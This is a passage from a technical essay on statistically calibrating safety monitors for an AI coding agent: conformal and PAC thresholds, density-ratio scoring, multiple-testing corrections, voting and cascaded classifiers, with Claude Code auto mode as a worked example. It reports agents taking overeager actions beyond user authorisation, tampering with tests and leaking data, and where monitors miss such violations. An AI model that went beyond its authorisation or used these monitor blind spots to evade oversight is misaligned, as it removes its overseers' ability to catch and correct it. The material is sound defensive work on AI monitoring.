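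The coding agent completes 2,995 sessions in well under a day, so most of the effort goes into labelling them. About three of those sessions will contain a violation. If reviewers overlook a violation of the kind the monitor checks for, that session's high score will probably become the threshold. The false alarm guarantee still holds, because the mistake can only raise the threshold, but the monitor becomes much less useful. In the normal model, violations score 3.93 on average, and a threshold at that level would miss half of them. A larger calibration set gives some protection, because a single session no longer determines the threshold.

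Coarse scores limit the false alarm rates a monitor can achieve. If a language model rates each action from 0 to 10 and 1% of harmless sessions contain a 10, the only threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below 0.1% is one that never raises an alarm. The guarantee still holds if the monitor raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

A calibration set can easily be too small, as happened in one of the four tests in Gao's audit, which covers a web agent working in customer-management software. Because several runs shared the same task template, Gao counted templates instead of runs and had only 23 harmless templates for calibration. The rule requires 29 for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit, so the monitors never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false alarm rate of zero, which seems right.

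A monitor calibrated on enough sessions can still miss attacks, and its guarantee can still fail when conditions change. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases, which was enough for both the 5% and 10% limits on false alarms. One monitor scored a random successful attack above a random harmless attempt 92% of the time, but at the threshold for the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 successful attacks. The thresholds for the 10% limit gave false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% for the main monitors. If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only 0.17%, so the two sets evidently differed.

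The same procedures can limit misses. The team records the highest score in each calibration session that contains a violation, and chooses the highest threshold that still triggers an alarm in enough of those sessions. Conformal risk control needs at least 19 violations of the relevant kind to limit misses to 5% on average, compared with 59 for the PAC guarantee.

### E-valuator's density-ratio score

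A single threshold on the monitor's raw score ignores the order of events. A score of 0.8 counts the same at the third action as at the 190th, and the same after a run of low scores as after a run of rising ones. E-valuator instead asks how much more likely the whole sequence of scores so far would be in a session that fails than in one that succeeds:

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

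These two densities are unknown, but Bayes' theorem lets us estimate their ratio with ordinary classifiers. For each step *t*, Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression to predict from the scores so far whether the session will succeed. They divide its predicted odds of failure by the overall odds of failure. If 1% of sessions fail and the classifier gives the current one a 10% chance of failing, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) × (0.99/0.01) = 11. They train the classifiers on half of the calibration data, then set a PAC threshold using the highest ratio from each successful session in the other half. Because the second half is separate, the false alarm guarantee holds even if the classifiers are poor, though the method then catches fewer failures.

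Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of question answering, with three agents. A failure here is a wrong answer, not a safety violation. A language model or a trained scoring model rated each step, and the ratings were fairly weak: the chance that a good step outranked a bad one, roughly speaking, was between 59% and 70%. They used 20% of the data for calibration and repeated the experiment on 50 random splits. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results at a 40% limit were:

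| Method | False alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, threshold set at the limit | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, uncalibrated threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, PAC threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Density ratio, PAC threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |

The two methods with a PAC threshold stayed within the limit on this dataset and the other five. E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the PAC threshold on raw scores, but the comparison isn't quite even because it also used far more of its allowance. The raw scores came from a language model that wrote its probabilities as text. Such models tend to give round numbers, so many sessions may have had the same worst score, which would explain why the threshold on raw scores left so much of the allowance unused.

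E-valuator also stopped failing sessions sooner. On the MATH dataset at a 30% limit, it took 5.5 steps on average, while every other method took at least 6.8. By cutting off sessions that were likely to fail, it kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. The alternatives needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

One of the alternatives adjusted the raw scores to make them accurate probabilities, which people also call calibration. This doesn't limit false alarms. In the paper's example, 99% of sessions have a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% have a 50% chance, and the monitor reports these chances correctly. A rule that stops every session with a chance of 1% or less stops about half of the sessions that would have succeeded, because about half of them are in the larger group. Its false alarm rate is therefore about 50%, not the 1% that the threshold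 might suggest.

E-valuator's classifiers would be difficult to train for the coding agent. They need examples of violations as well as harmless sessions, and there may be a separate classifier for each of 200 steps. The E-valuator experiments had plenty of failures to train on, but real violations by the coding agent are too rare. The company would have to rely on test violations, and the density ratio would be estimated from those.

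### Is a single threshold enough?

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with two simpler monitors in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. The simpler monitors apply one threshold to the raw score, which one sets by conformal risk control and the other by an upper confidence bound. One version of E-valuator uses the PAC threshold, and the "anytime" version uses a threshold from theory without calibrating the maxima. All four received the same scores and calibration data.

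On mathematics problems, the two E-valuators caught roughly as many wrong solutions as the simple monitors. The simple monitors raised alarms about halfway through a solution, and the E-valuators considerably later. On conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers, E-valuator with the PAC threshold caught the most. On another set of harmful outputs, for which the scoring model had been specially trained, the single thresholds caught the most, nearly all of them.

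The result on speed seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found E-valuator faster. Part of the explanation may be how each team measured speed. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures that a monitor caught. If E-valuator caught the same easy failures at the same time as a simple monitor, and also caught some difficult ones near the end of the session, its average delay would be longer even though it was never slower on any failure. This can't fully explain the result where both methods caught about the same number of failures, but it makes the comparison less clear.

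The papers also report conflicting results on how many failures a single threshold catches. An upper confidence bound on raw scores is almost the same method as the PAC threshold on raw scores that did so badly on HotpotQA. The difference is most likely due to the quality of the scores. The newer comparison used a stronger scoring model for its mathematics problems, and a good score may leave the density ratio little to add. Replacing that model with the generating model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50% at a 30% limit. None of the four monitors made up for that drop. For the coding agent, a single threshold on a good score looks like the sensible place to start.

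The anytime version of E-valuator broke its guarantee on solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model that solved only 26% of the problems, exceeding both the 5% and the 10% limits. Its threshold is 1/*a*, where *a* is the limit, so a 5% limit gives a threshold of 20. With the true densities, the ratio has an expected value of 1 at every step of a successful session, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/*a* is then at most *a*. With estimated densities, the expected value may not be 1. If the estimate were always twice the true ratio, it would reach 20 whenever the true ratio reached 10, which could happen in up to 10% of successful sessions instead of 5%. Real estimation errors vary from step to step, which can be worse, because the session's maximum tends to come from steps where the classifier overestimates the ratio. A PAC threshold avoids this problem because doubling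 the estimates also doubles the calibration maxima, and the threshold rises with them.

### Searching for a threshold is multiple testing

All of these procedures compare many thresholds on the same calibration data and keep one that passes. This is multiple testing again, but the null hypothesis is now that a threshold's false alarm rate is above *a*, so passing a bad threshold is a false rejection. Without a correction, the probability of a false rejection can approach 1 as the team tries more thresholds, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

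A search over a single threshold escapes this because the false alarm rate can only fall as the threshold rises, so all the bad thresholds are below all the good ones. If the team tests from the highest threshold downwards and stops at the first that fails, it can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test. The chance of that is at most *d*, whether the team considers ten thresholds or ten thousand. The miss rate can only rise as the threshold rises, so the same argument works for it in the opposite direction.

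The argument fails when an error rate, such as the share of alarms that are false, can go both up and down as the threshold rises. A higher threshold might reduce a day's alarms from four true and four false to one true and three false, which raises the false share from 50% to 75%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can then have an average loss arbitrarily close to the worst possible. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but is practical only if the loss rarely changes direction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees to more general cases.

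Teams also choose among settings that have no natural order, such as different instructions for a language model that acts as a judge. For these, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) calculates a p-value for each setting and applies a standard correction. With the simplest, the Bonferroni correction, each of 50 settings must pass at *d*/50, or 0.1% instead of 5%. For the coding agent, this raises the minimum number of harmless sessions from 2,995 to 6,905. The team can instead fix an order before looking at the calibration data, test each setting at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. This needs no correction, for the same reason as before, but a poor order could end the search before it reaches a good setting.

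*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies such a correction to a guardrail that withdraws suspicious statements while a language model is writing and has the model try again. The guardrail has several adjustable settings, so the method divides the permitted failure probability among all combinations of settings and certifies those that pass. But it measures risk by the guardrail model's own estimate of whether a text is unsafe, so the certificate doesn't cover harmful text that the guardrail fails to recognise.

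The team could also split its data, choosing a setting on one part and calibrating that setting's threshold on the other. The second part would need only 2,995 harmless sessions, no matter how many settings the team tried on the first.

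## Dividing the false-alarm budget among monitors

Calibration keeps each monitor within whatever limit the team chooses for it, so the team now has to split the 1% session budget into ten limits. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides it equally. With *m* monitors and a budget *a*, each monitor may interrupt at most *a*/*m* of harmless sessions, here 0.1%. If $A_i$ is the event that monitor *i* raises an alarm in a harmless session, then

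$$P(A_1\cup\dots\cup A_m)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^m P(A_i)\;\le\; m\cdot\frac{a}{m}=a.$$

The left inequality is the union bound, the earlier upper bound on a combined error rate, which holds whether or not the errors are independent. *Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) states that the Bonferroni correction presumes independence, but this is a mistake, because the union-bound argument it cites for the correction doesn't need that assumption. Correlated errors only leave part of the budget unused. If all ten monitors erred on the same sessions, the system would interrupt 0.1% of harmless sessions instead of 1%.

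### Unequal shares

The team can also divide the false-alarm budget $a$ unequally by giving monitor *i* a limit of $w_i a$. The same proof works as long as the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The team has to fix the weights before it sees the sessions, because otherwise it could move the budget to whichever monitor happened to have a high score.

The coding agent's written budget is weighted in this way, with 0.125% for each severe monitor and 0.05% for each moderate one. We can check what that split implies about severity. Let $v_i$ be the harm a monitor could prevent, meaning how often its kind of violation occurs times how bad each one is. At the best split, a little extra budget prevents the same amount of harm wherever the team spends it. In the normal model, where a violation raises the score by *d* standard deviations, this happens when the thresholds of any two monitors differ by

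$$c_j-c_i=\frac{\ln(v_i/v_j)}{d}.$$

The severe and moderate thresholds are 3.02 and 3.29, and *d* is 3.93, so the split is optimal if severe violations are about 2.9 times as harmful as moderate ones and equally common. If they were 20 times as harmful, the best false-alarm limits within the same total would be 0.18% for severe violations and 0.012% for moderate ones. The miss rate would fall only from 18% to 15% for severe violations, but rise from 26% to 40% for moderate ones.

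Šidák's correction is slightly more generous than Bonferroni's. If the monitors err independently and each has a limit *b*, a harmless session passes all of them with probability at least $(1-b)^m$. Setting this equal to 1 − *a* gives

$$b=1-(1-a)^{1/m}.$$

For ten monitors and a 1% budget, that is 0.1005% instead of 0.1%. It would allow about one more false alarm every four days, so it isn't worth having to argue that the monitors are independent. (If they turned out not to be, the combined rate could at worst reach 1.0045%.)

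Positive dependence would help substantially. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the largest safe limit per test in three cases. For the coding agent, these limits are 0.1% with no assumption about dependence, 0.1005% with independence, and the full 1% if all ten p-values always move together. Real monitors are probably somewhere between the last two cases, and to benefit from this, a team has to measure the dependence instead of assuming it.

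### Holm's method

So far the only decision has been whether to interrupt the session. A reviewer who opens a paused session also wants to know which behaviours the evidence supports. Holm's method can identify more of them than Bonferroni's, with the same false-alarm guarantee.

It works with p-values, which a team can get from the calibration set. For each monitor, take the session's highest score so far and count how many of the *n* harmless calibration sessions have a maximum at least as high. Then

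$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration maxima at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

The highest score so far in a session can only rise, so the p-value can only fall. If harmless sessions are exchangeable, the final p-value is valid, so checking the p-value during the session does not add false alarms.

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with *a*/*m*, the next with *a*/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Suppose the coding agent's ten monitors give these three smallest p-values:

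| Monitor | p-value | Holm's limit | Bonferroni's limit | Holm's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked passwords | 0.00060 | 1%/10 = 0.00100 | 0.00100 | Alarm |
| Deleted files | 0.00105 | 1%/9 = 0.00111 | 0.00100 | Alarm |
| Tampering with tests | 0.00200 | 1%/8 = 0.00125 | 0.00100 | Stop |

Bonferroni would report only the leaked password, while Holm also reports the deleted files.

To see why this is safe, let $m_0$ be the number of behaviours absent from the session, and consider the first false alarm in the sorted order. Every alarm before it was correct, so at least $m_0$ behaviours remain at that step, and the limit is at most $a/m_0$. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ absent behaviours to have a p-value of $a/m_0$ or less. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most *a*, again without assuming independence.

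Holm's method can't catch a session that Bonferroni would miss, because both methods start with the same comparison. It can only flag more behaviours after the first alarm. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) explains that Holm's method is a special case of closed testing, which reports a behaviour only if a valid test rejects every combination of null hypotheses that includes that behaviour's null. A team can therefore build similar methods from other ways of combining p-values.

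### Averaging p-values

Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest of the *m* p-values by *m* to get a valid p-value for the whole session. This ignores the rest of the evidence, which seems wasteful when all ten monitors give moderately low p-values. Averaging the p-values uses all of them, but doesn't produce a valid p-value. Suppose there are two monitors, and that in 2% of harmless sessions their p-values both lie between 0 and 0.02 and always add up to 0.02. Each p-value can still be uniform between 0 and 1 across all harmless sessions, as required. But the average is 0.01 in those 2% of sessions, so raising an alarm whenever the average is 0.01 or less would give a false alarm rate of 2% instead of the intended 1%.

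Doubling the average fixes this. Vovk and Wang attribute the result to Rüschendorf and, independently, Meng: twice the mean is a valid p-value under any dependence, and no smaller factor works in general. They add similar rules for other averages. The geometric mean needs a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, and for ten p-values the harmonic mean needs about 4.6. (E-values, another measure of evidence, need no such factor.)

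Here are the combined p-values for two sets of ten monitors:

| Rule | All ten p-values are 0.004 | One is 0.0005, nine are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (ten times the smallest) | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Harmonic mean × 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Geometric mean × 2.7 | 0.011 | 0.68 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.008 | 0.90 |

At a 1% limit, twice the mean is the only rule that raises an alarm in the first column, and Bonferroni is the only one that does in the second. In general, twice the mean gives a smaller combined p-value than Bonferroni when the smallest p-value is more than 2/*m* times the mean, which is a fifth of the mean with ten monitors. This can't happen with two monitors, because the smallest p-value would have to exceed the mean. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021) show in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* that, for two p-values, no other rule that treats them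 alike and is valid under any dependence ever gives a smaller combined p-value than Bonferroni.

For the coding agent, averaging would be a bad choice. Twice the mean is at most 1% only if the ten p-values add up to 0.05 or less, so a single monitor with a p-value above 0.05 can prevent an alarm. A leaked password, for instance, would not normally lower the p-value of a monitor for test tampering. Averaging suits monitors that look for the same behaviour, such as five language-model judges with differently worded instructions. The company could average within such a group and then use Bonferroni across groups. It has to choose the rule in advance, because applying all four rules and keeping the smallest result would be another case of multiple testing.

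### One threshold for all monitors

All of these rules are valid under any dependence, so they have to allow for the worst case. Joint calibration instead measures how the monitors' errors overlap. It extends the earlier method of taking each session's highest score, which turned 200 checks by one monitor into a single test, to all ten monitors at once:

1. On one set of harmless sessions, the team finds a common scale for the monitors' scores. It could, for instance, subtract each monitor's average session maximum and divide by the standard deviation.
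2. On a separate set of harmless sessions, it converts every score to that scale and records the highest value in each session, over all ten monitors and all actions.
3. It sets one threshold from these maxima, just as it would for a single monitor.

The system raises an alarm as soon as any monitor's converted score exceeds the threshold. The guarantee is the same as for a single monitor, and overlap between monitors wastes none of the budget. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which uses session maxima for a robot monitor, notes that the conformal threshold's false alarm rate is below the limit by less than 1/(*n* + 1). The same is true for a maximum over ten monitors, if no two maxima are equal.

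Joint calibration also needs fewer sessions, because it estimates a 1% tail instead of a 0.1% tail. By the earlier sample size rule, a 1% limit with a 5% chance of calibration failure requires 299 harmless sessions, compared with 2,995 for each of ten monitors at 0.1%. If the ten monitors share their sessions, they need 5,296 to keep the chance that any of them exceeds its limit to 5%.

With 299 sessions, the threshold must be the largest maximum, which gives an average false alarm rate of 0.33%. A larger set uses more of the budget. With 2,995 sessions, the joint threshold is the 21st largest maximum and the average rate is 0.70%, whereas ten separate thresholds set on the same sessions would give a rate of at most 0.33%. In the normal model with a shift of 3.93, the joint threshold would miss about 23% of violations and the separate ones 30%, even if the monitors were independent.

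Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compared the two approaches on a detector that checks whether an image generator is reproducing one of its training images. The detector checks at 18 steps while the image takes shape, so the family is 18 looks by one detector, not several monitors, but the calculation is the same. The limit was 5% of harmless runs:

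| | Bonferroni over 18 steps | Threshold from run maxima |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest calibration set | 359 runs | 19 runs |
| Actual false alarm rate | 1.7% to 2.1% | 4.4% to 5.0% |
| Copied images detected | 99.4% | 99.6% to 99.8% |

Scores at neighbouring steps were similar, so the Bonferroni correction left more than half of its false-alarm budget unused. The unused budget barely affected whether copied images were detected, because they were easy to recognise. But the joint threshold detected them earlier, and much earlier with one of the two scores tested.

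Timans and colleagues found a clearer benefit from joint calibration when predicting 16 product prices at once. They wanted all 16 true prices to fall inside the predicted intervals 90% of the time. This happened 50% of the time without a correction and 96% of the time with a Bonferroni correction. Joint calibration hit the 90% target with intervals 29% narrower than Bonferroni's.

#### Choosing the common scale

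Joint calibration is valid with any scale the team fixes in advance, but a poor scale can let one monitor use up most of the false-alarm budget. If one monitor's scores run from 0 to 100 and the others' from 0 to 1, the highest score will nearly always come from the first, and the shared threshold will be too high for the others to reach. In a test on website traffic, Timans and colleagues took the maximum of unscaled errors and got intervals with an average width of 54, wider than Bonferroni's 47. Converting the errors to ranks reduced the width to 32.

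Ranks need a lot of data, though. Suppose the team ranks each new score against the scores from 299 earlier harmless sessions. A monitor will score one harmless session in 300 higher than all the earlier ones, and with ten independent monitors, at least one will do so in 3.3% of sessions. These sessions all tie at the top of the scale, so the team can only stay within a 1% limit by setting a threshold that never raises an alarm. A scale based on averages and standard deviations avoids this ceiling and needs far fewer sessions. The sessions used to find the scale are separate from the 299.

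Finding the scale and setting the threshold on the same sessions would save data but weaken the guarantee. Each calibration session would help determine the scale used to rank it, while a new session would not, so the two would no longer be exchangeable. The rank method of Timans and colleagues has this problem. With 99 harmless sessions, ten independent monitors and a 1% limit, it would set each monitor's threshold at its highest calibration score. Each monitor would then raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless sessions, and the system would do so on nearly 10%. Simulations by Timans and colleagues suggest that independent tests need roughly 100 samples each, or 1,000 sessions for ten monitors. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which predicts failures in teams of AI agents, also uses the same runs for both purposes, so it describes its 5% limit as nominal, not guaranteed.

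#### When a monitor changes

The joint threshold is valid only for the ten monitors used to calculate it. If the company retrains one of them or adds an eleventh, it has to run the new monitor on the calibration sessions and recalculate the maxima. With Bonferroni, it would calibrate only the new monitor, provided some of the false-alarm budget is still unassigned. Removing a monitor keeps the false-alarm guarantee in both cases, since the maximum over fewer monitors can't be higher.

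Recalculating takes little work if the company stores its labelled sessions, but it needs scores from every monitor on every session, which may be hard to collect when different teams or suppliers run the monitors. Joint calibration also gains little if the monitors' false alarms rarely overlap, because Bonferroni limits then leave little of the budget unused. A team could start with Bonferroni limits, measure what share of harmless sessions the whole system interrupts, and switch to joint calibration if that share is far below 1%.

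### What each extra monitor costs

A smaller share of the budget means a higher threshold and more missed violations. Suppose a violation raises a normally distributed score by three standard deviations, a weaker signal than the 3.93 in the earlier examples. The table shows the chance of detecting it when several tests share a 1% budget equally:

| Tests sharing the budget | Limit per test | Threshold | Violations detected |
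|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.88 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.72 | 24% |
| 2,000 | 0.0005% | 4.42 | 8% |

The last row shows the result of dividing the coding agent's budget among all 2,000 decisions in a session, if the violation showed up in only one of them. Taking session maxima avoids most of that loss. Accounting for correlation between monitors can recover some of the rest. If the ten monitors were five pairs that always erred together, joint calibration would allow each monitor a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, and detection would rise from 46% to 55%.

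The table also shows why adding a monitor can reduce total detection. A monitor with a shift of three standard deviations and the whole 1% budget catches 75% of violations. If a second monitor for the same behaviour has a shift of only one, and each gets 0.5%, the first catches 66% and the second 6%. Their combined total is 68% if their misses are independent, and would be only 72% even if they never caught the same violation. With an equal split and independent misses, the second monitor improves the total only if its shift is above about 1.9. A team can avoid the loss by giving the weak monitor a much smaller share, or none.

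A monitor for a new kind of violation is easier to justify, because the system would otherwise miss that kind completely. In this example, adding a tenth monitor lowers the detection rate of the other nine by about 1.3 percentage points. The tenth catches 46% of the violations it targets, so it increases the total number caught as long as that kind makes up at least 2.6% of all violations. An even rarer kind would be worth monitoring if it were especially harmful.

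Experiments with several monitors often don't account for this. Leong tested whether additional classifiers could detect attacks on a safety classifier. The attacks added a short, computer-optimised string to harmful requests, and the main classifier scored 49 of the resulting prompts as safe. Each additional classifier raised an alarm if its score differed from the main classifier's by more than it did on 95% of clean inputs. The best single additional classifier caught 46 of the 49, the best pair caught 48, and adding a third caught no more.

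Leong didn't adjust the thresholds for the number of classifiers. Each has a nominal false alarm rate of 5% on clean inputs, so the combined rate could be 5% to 10% for two classifiers and 5% to 15% for three. The pair's two extra detections may therefore come from a larger false alarm budget rather than from a difference in how the second classifier assesses the prompts. Leong notes this and treats the figures as an upper bound on what the same classifiers would detect at a fixed false alarm rate. The best pair was also picked using the same 49 prompts, which favours it a little further.

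*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots for failures by combining a detector that looks for signs of failure in the current camera image with a predictor that estimates the risk of the robot's next movements. Liu and colleagues calibrate the two separately to the same false-alarm rate *a*, and the system raises an alarm if either does. They point out that limiting each rate to *a* guarantees only that the combined rate is at most 2*a*. Even the limit of *a* on each is not guaranteed here, because the calibration uses ordinary sample percentiles without the small correction that a guarantee requires.

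In one test at a nominal 15%, with a robot-control model called OpenVLA, there were 75 successful and 75 failed runs:

| | False alarms in 75 successful runs | Failures caught out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 14 (19%) | 45 (60%) |
| Predictor alone | 13 (17%) | 58 (77%) |
| Either one | 21 (28%) | 62 (83%) |

Compared with the predictor alone, the combination caught four more failures and raised eight more false alarms. With a threshold low enough to raise the same 21 false alarms, the predictor alone might have caught at least as many failures, but the table doesn't show whether it would have. With a different control model, the combination raised false alarms in 3 of 90 successful runs, far below 15%. In both cases, the nominal level poorly predicted the combined rate.

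ReAP would need only a small change to get a joint guarantee. In the version with the best results, Liu and colleagues calibrate each branch on every run's largest scaled deviation from a typical run, much as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* does, and they learn the typical run from separate data. The two branches' deviations are already on a common scale, so taking the larger one in each run and setting a single conformal threshold would limit the combined false alarm rate to 15%, as long as new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

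## Requiring a second monitor to confirm an alarm

So far, any one of the ten monitors could interrupt a session by itself, so every extra monitor used up some of the false-alarm budget. If the company has two monitors for the same behaviour, it can instead interrupt only when both raise an alarm. This reduces false alarms but increases misses, by amounts that depend on whether the monitors err on the same sessions.

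Let the monitors have false alarm rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ and miss rates $b_1$ and $b_2$. A false alarm now requires two mistakes at once:

$$P(\text{false alarm})=a_1\,P(\text{2 alarms}\mid\text{1 alarms, harmless})=a_1a_2+c_H.$$

Here $c_H$ is the covariance of the two alarms among harmless sessions, or how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. A miss requires only one mistake, because either monitor can prevent the alarm:

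$$P(\text{miss})=b_1+b_2-P(\text{both miss})=b_1+b_2-b_1b_2-c_V,$$

where $c_V$ is the covariance of the two misses among violations.

Multiplying the two false alarm rates is therefore valid only if $c_H$ is zero, which means the errors are independent given the true state. Only correlation among harmless sessions matters here, not the correlation over all sessions that arises because both monitors raise more alarms on violations. With no assumption about dependence, the combined false alarm rate is at most the smaller of $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the combined miss rate is at least the larger of $b_1$ and $b_2$.

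A small share of unusual sessions can make the product of the monitors' false alarm rates far too low. Suppose 2% of harmless sessions involve test files full of fake passwords, and each of two password monitors raises an alarm on half of these sessions and on no other harmless ones. Each monitor then has a false alarm rate of 1%, so the product is 0.01%, or one false alarm every two days. But even if the monitors are independent within the sessions with fake passwords, both raise an alarm on a quarter of them, which is 0.5% of all harmless sessions, or 25 a day.

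Medical screening has the same problem. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give results for people who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors were independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that people often assume independence anyway because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

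### Votes

A vote raises an alarm when at least *k* of *n* monitors do. Requiring two of three monitors can reduce both false alarms and misses, because one mistaken monitor can't cause either on its own. If each monitor has a false alarm rate *a* and the errors are independent, the vote has a false alarm rate of $3a^2(1-a)+a^3$. The same formula gives the vote's miss rate if *a* is replaced with each monitor's miss rate.

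If the monitors' false alarms are not independent, a two-out-of-three vote can have a higher false alarm rate than a single monitor. Each false alarm from the vote requires at least two individual false alarms, so the vote's rate can be as high as half the sum of the three monitors' rates. For three monitors at 1% each, that is 1.5%.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. They asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review, and collected 174,384 votes. They estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that would produce such votes, separately for good and bad items. For openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6 in both cases. For repeated answers from the same model,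 the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three answers was hardly better than a single answer.

The table shows how a correlation of 0.6 affects monitors that each have a 1% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Alarm when | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.6 | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
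| One monitor does | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Either of two does | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4% | 10% |
| Both of two do | 0.01% | 0.19% | 36% | 30% |
| Two of three do | 0.03% | 0.42% | 10% | 17% |
| Most of a very large number do | 0% | 0.13% | 0% | 14% |

The last row comes from a formula in Li and Hai's paper. If one monitor has an error rate *e* below one half and the scores have correlation *r*, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

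$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt r}\right)$$

as the number of voters grows, where Φ is the normal distribution function. More voters average out their separate mistakes but not the shared ones. (Several of the models in the study were close to guessing on some tasks, so a correlation of 0.6 may not carry over to good monitors.)

Choosing *k* well matters more than modelling the dependence precisely. On held-out items, Li and Hai compared a simple majority with the *k* that minimised expected cost. Choosing *k* this way while assuming independence achieved 82% of the total improvement, and modelling the dependence added the other 18%. So the independence assumption may be good enough for choosing a voting rule even when it predicts the resulting error rates badly.

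None of this applies to the coding agent's ten monitors as currently set up. They check for different behaviours, so a rule requiring two alarms would miss nearly every leaked password.

### A cascade in use: Claude Code's auto mode

Running two monitors on everything takes a lot of compute. A cascade runs a monitor that uses less compute on everything, and a stronger one only on what the first flags. If the system acts only when the stronger monitor also flags it, its decisions and error rates are the same as if both had checked everything.

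Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives the error rates of a real cascade. In auto mode, as described earlier, a classifier blocks risky actions and the coding agent looks for another route. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. It outputs yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, but reasons before deciding.

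Anthropic reports rates for the filter and for the full pipeline, and the formulas for two monitors give the reasoning step's own rates. The reasoning step blocks 0.4/8.5, or about 4.7%, of the harmless actions that the filter flags. It clears (17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6), or about 11%, of the overeager actions (those in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised) that the filter flags.

| | Filter alone | Reasoning step, on flagged actions | Full pipeline |
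|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 11% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic actions) | 1.8% | 4.0% | 5.7% |

The 4.7% applies only to actions the filter has already flagged, so we can't infer from it alone how often the reasoning step would block harmless actions if it checked all of them. If the two stages made mistakes independently, that rate would also be 4.7%. But they use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so the reasoning step's mistakes are probably concentrated among the flagged actions, and its rate on all harmless actions could be as low as 0.4%. If a team tested the reasoning step by itself, found a rate of 0.5% and multiplied it by 8.5%, it would predict a false alarm rate of 0.04% for the pipeline, a tenth of the real rate.

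The miss rates are much less certain than the false alarm rate. A rate of 17% is nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs, and the 11% is approximate too. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and actions that nobody noticed could be harder to catch.

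In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A third stage that read the same conversation could easily make the same mistake.

### Retries and repeated blocks

A false alarm rate of 0.4% per action is high for a long session. If false blocks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 33% in a session with 100 checked actions (1 − 0.996^100) and 50% in a session with about 173. If auto mode checked all 200 actions in each of the invented coding agent's sessions and every block paused the session, it would interrupt 55% of harmless sessions. Reducing that share to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.005% per action, 80 times lower.

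Auto mode avoids this by letting the session continue. The agent receives a refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block, so a false block usually leads to one retry. The system asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total.

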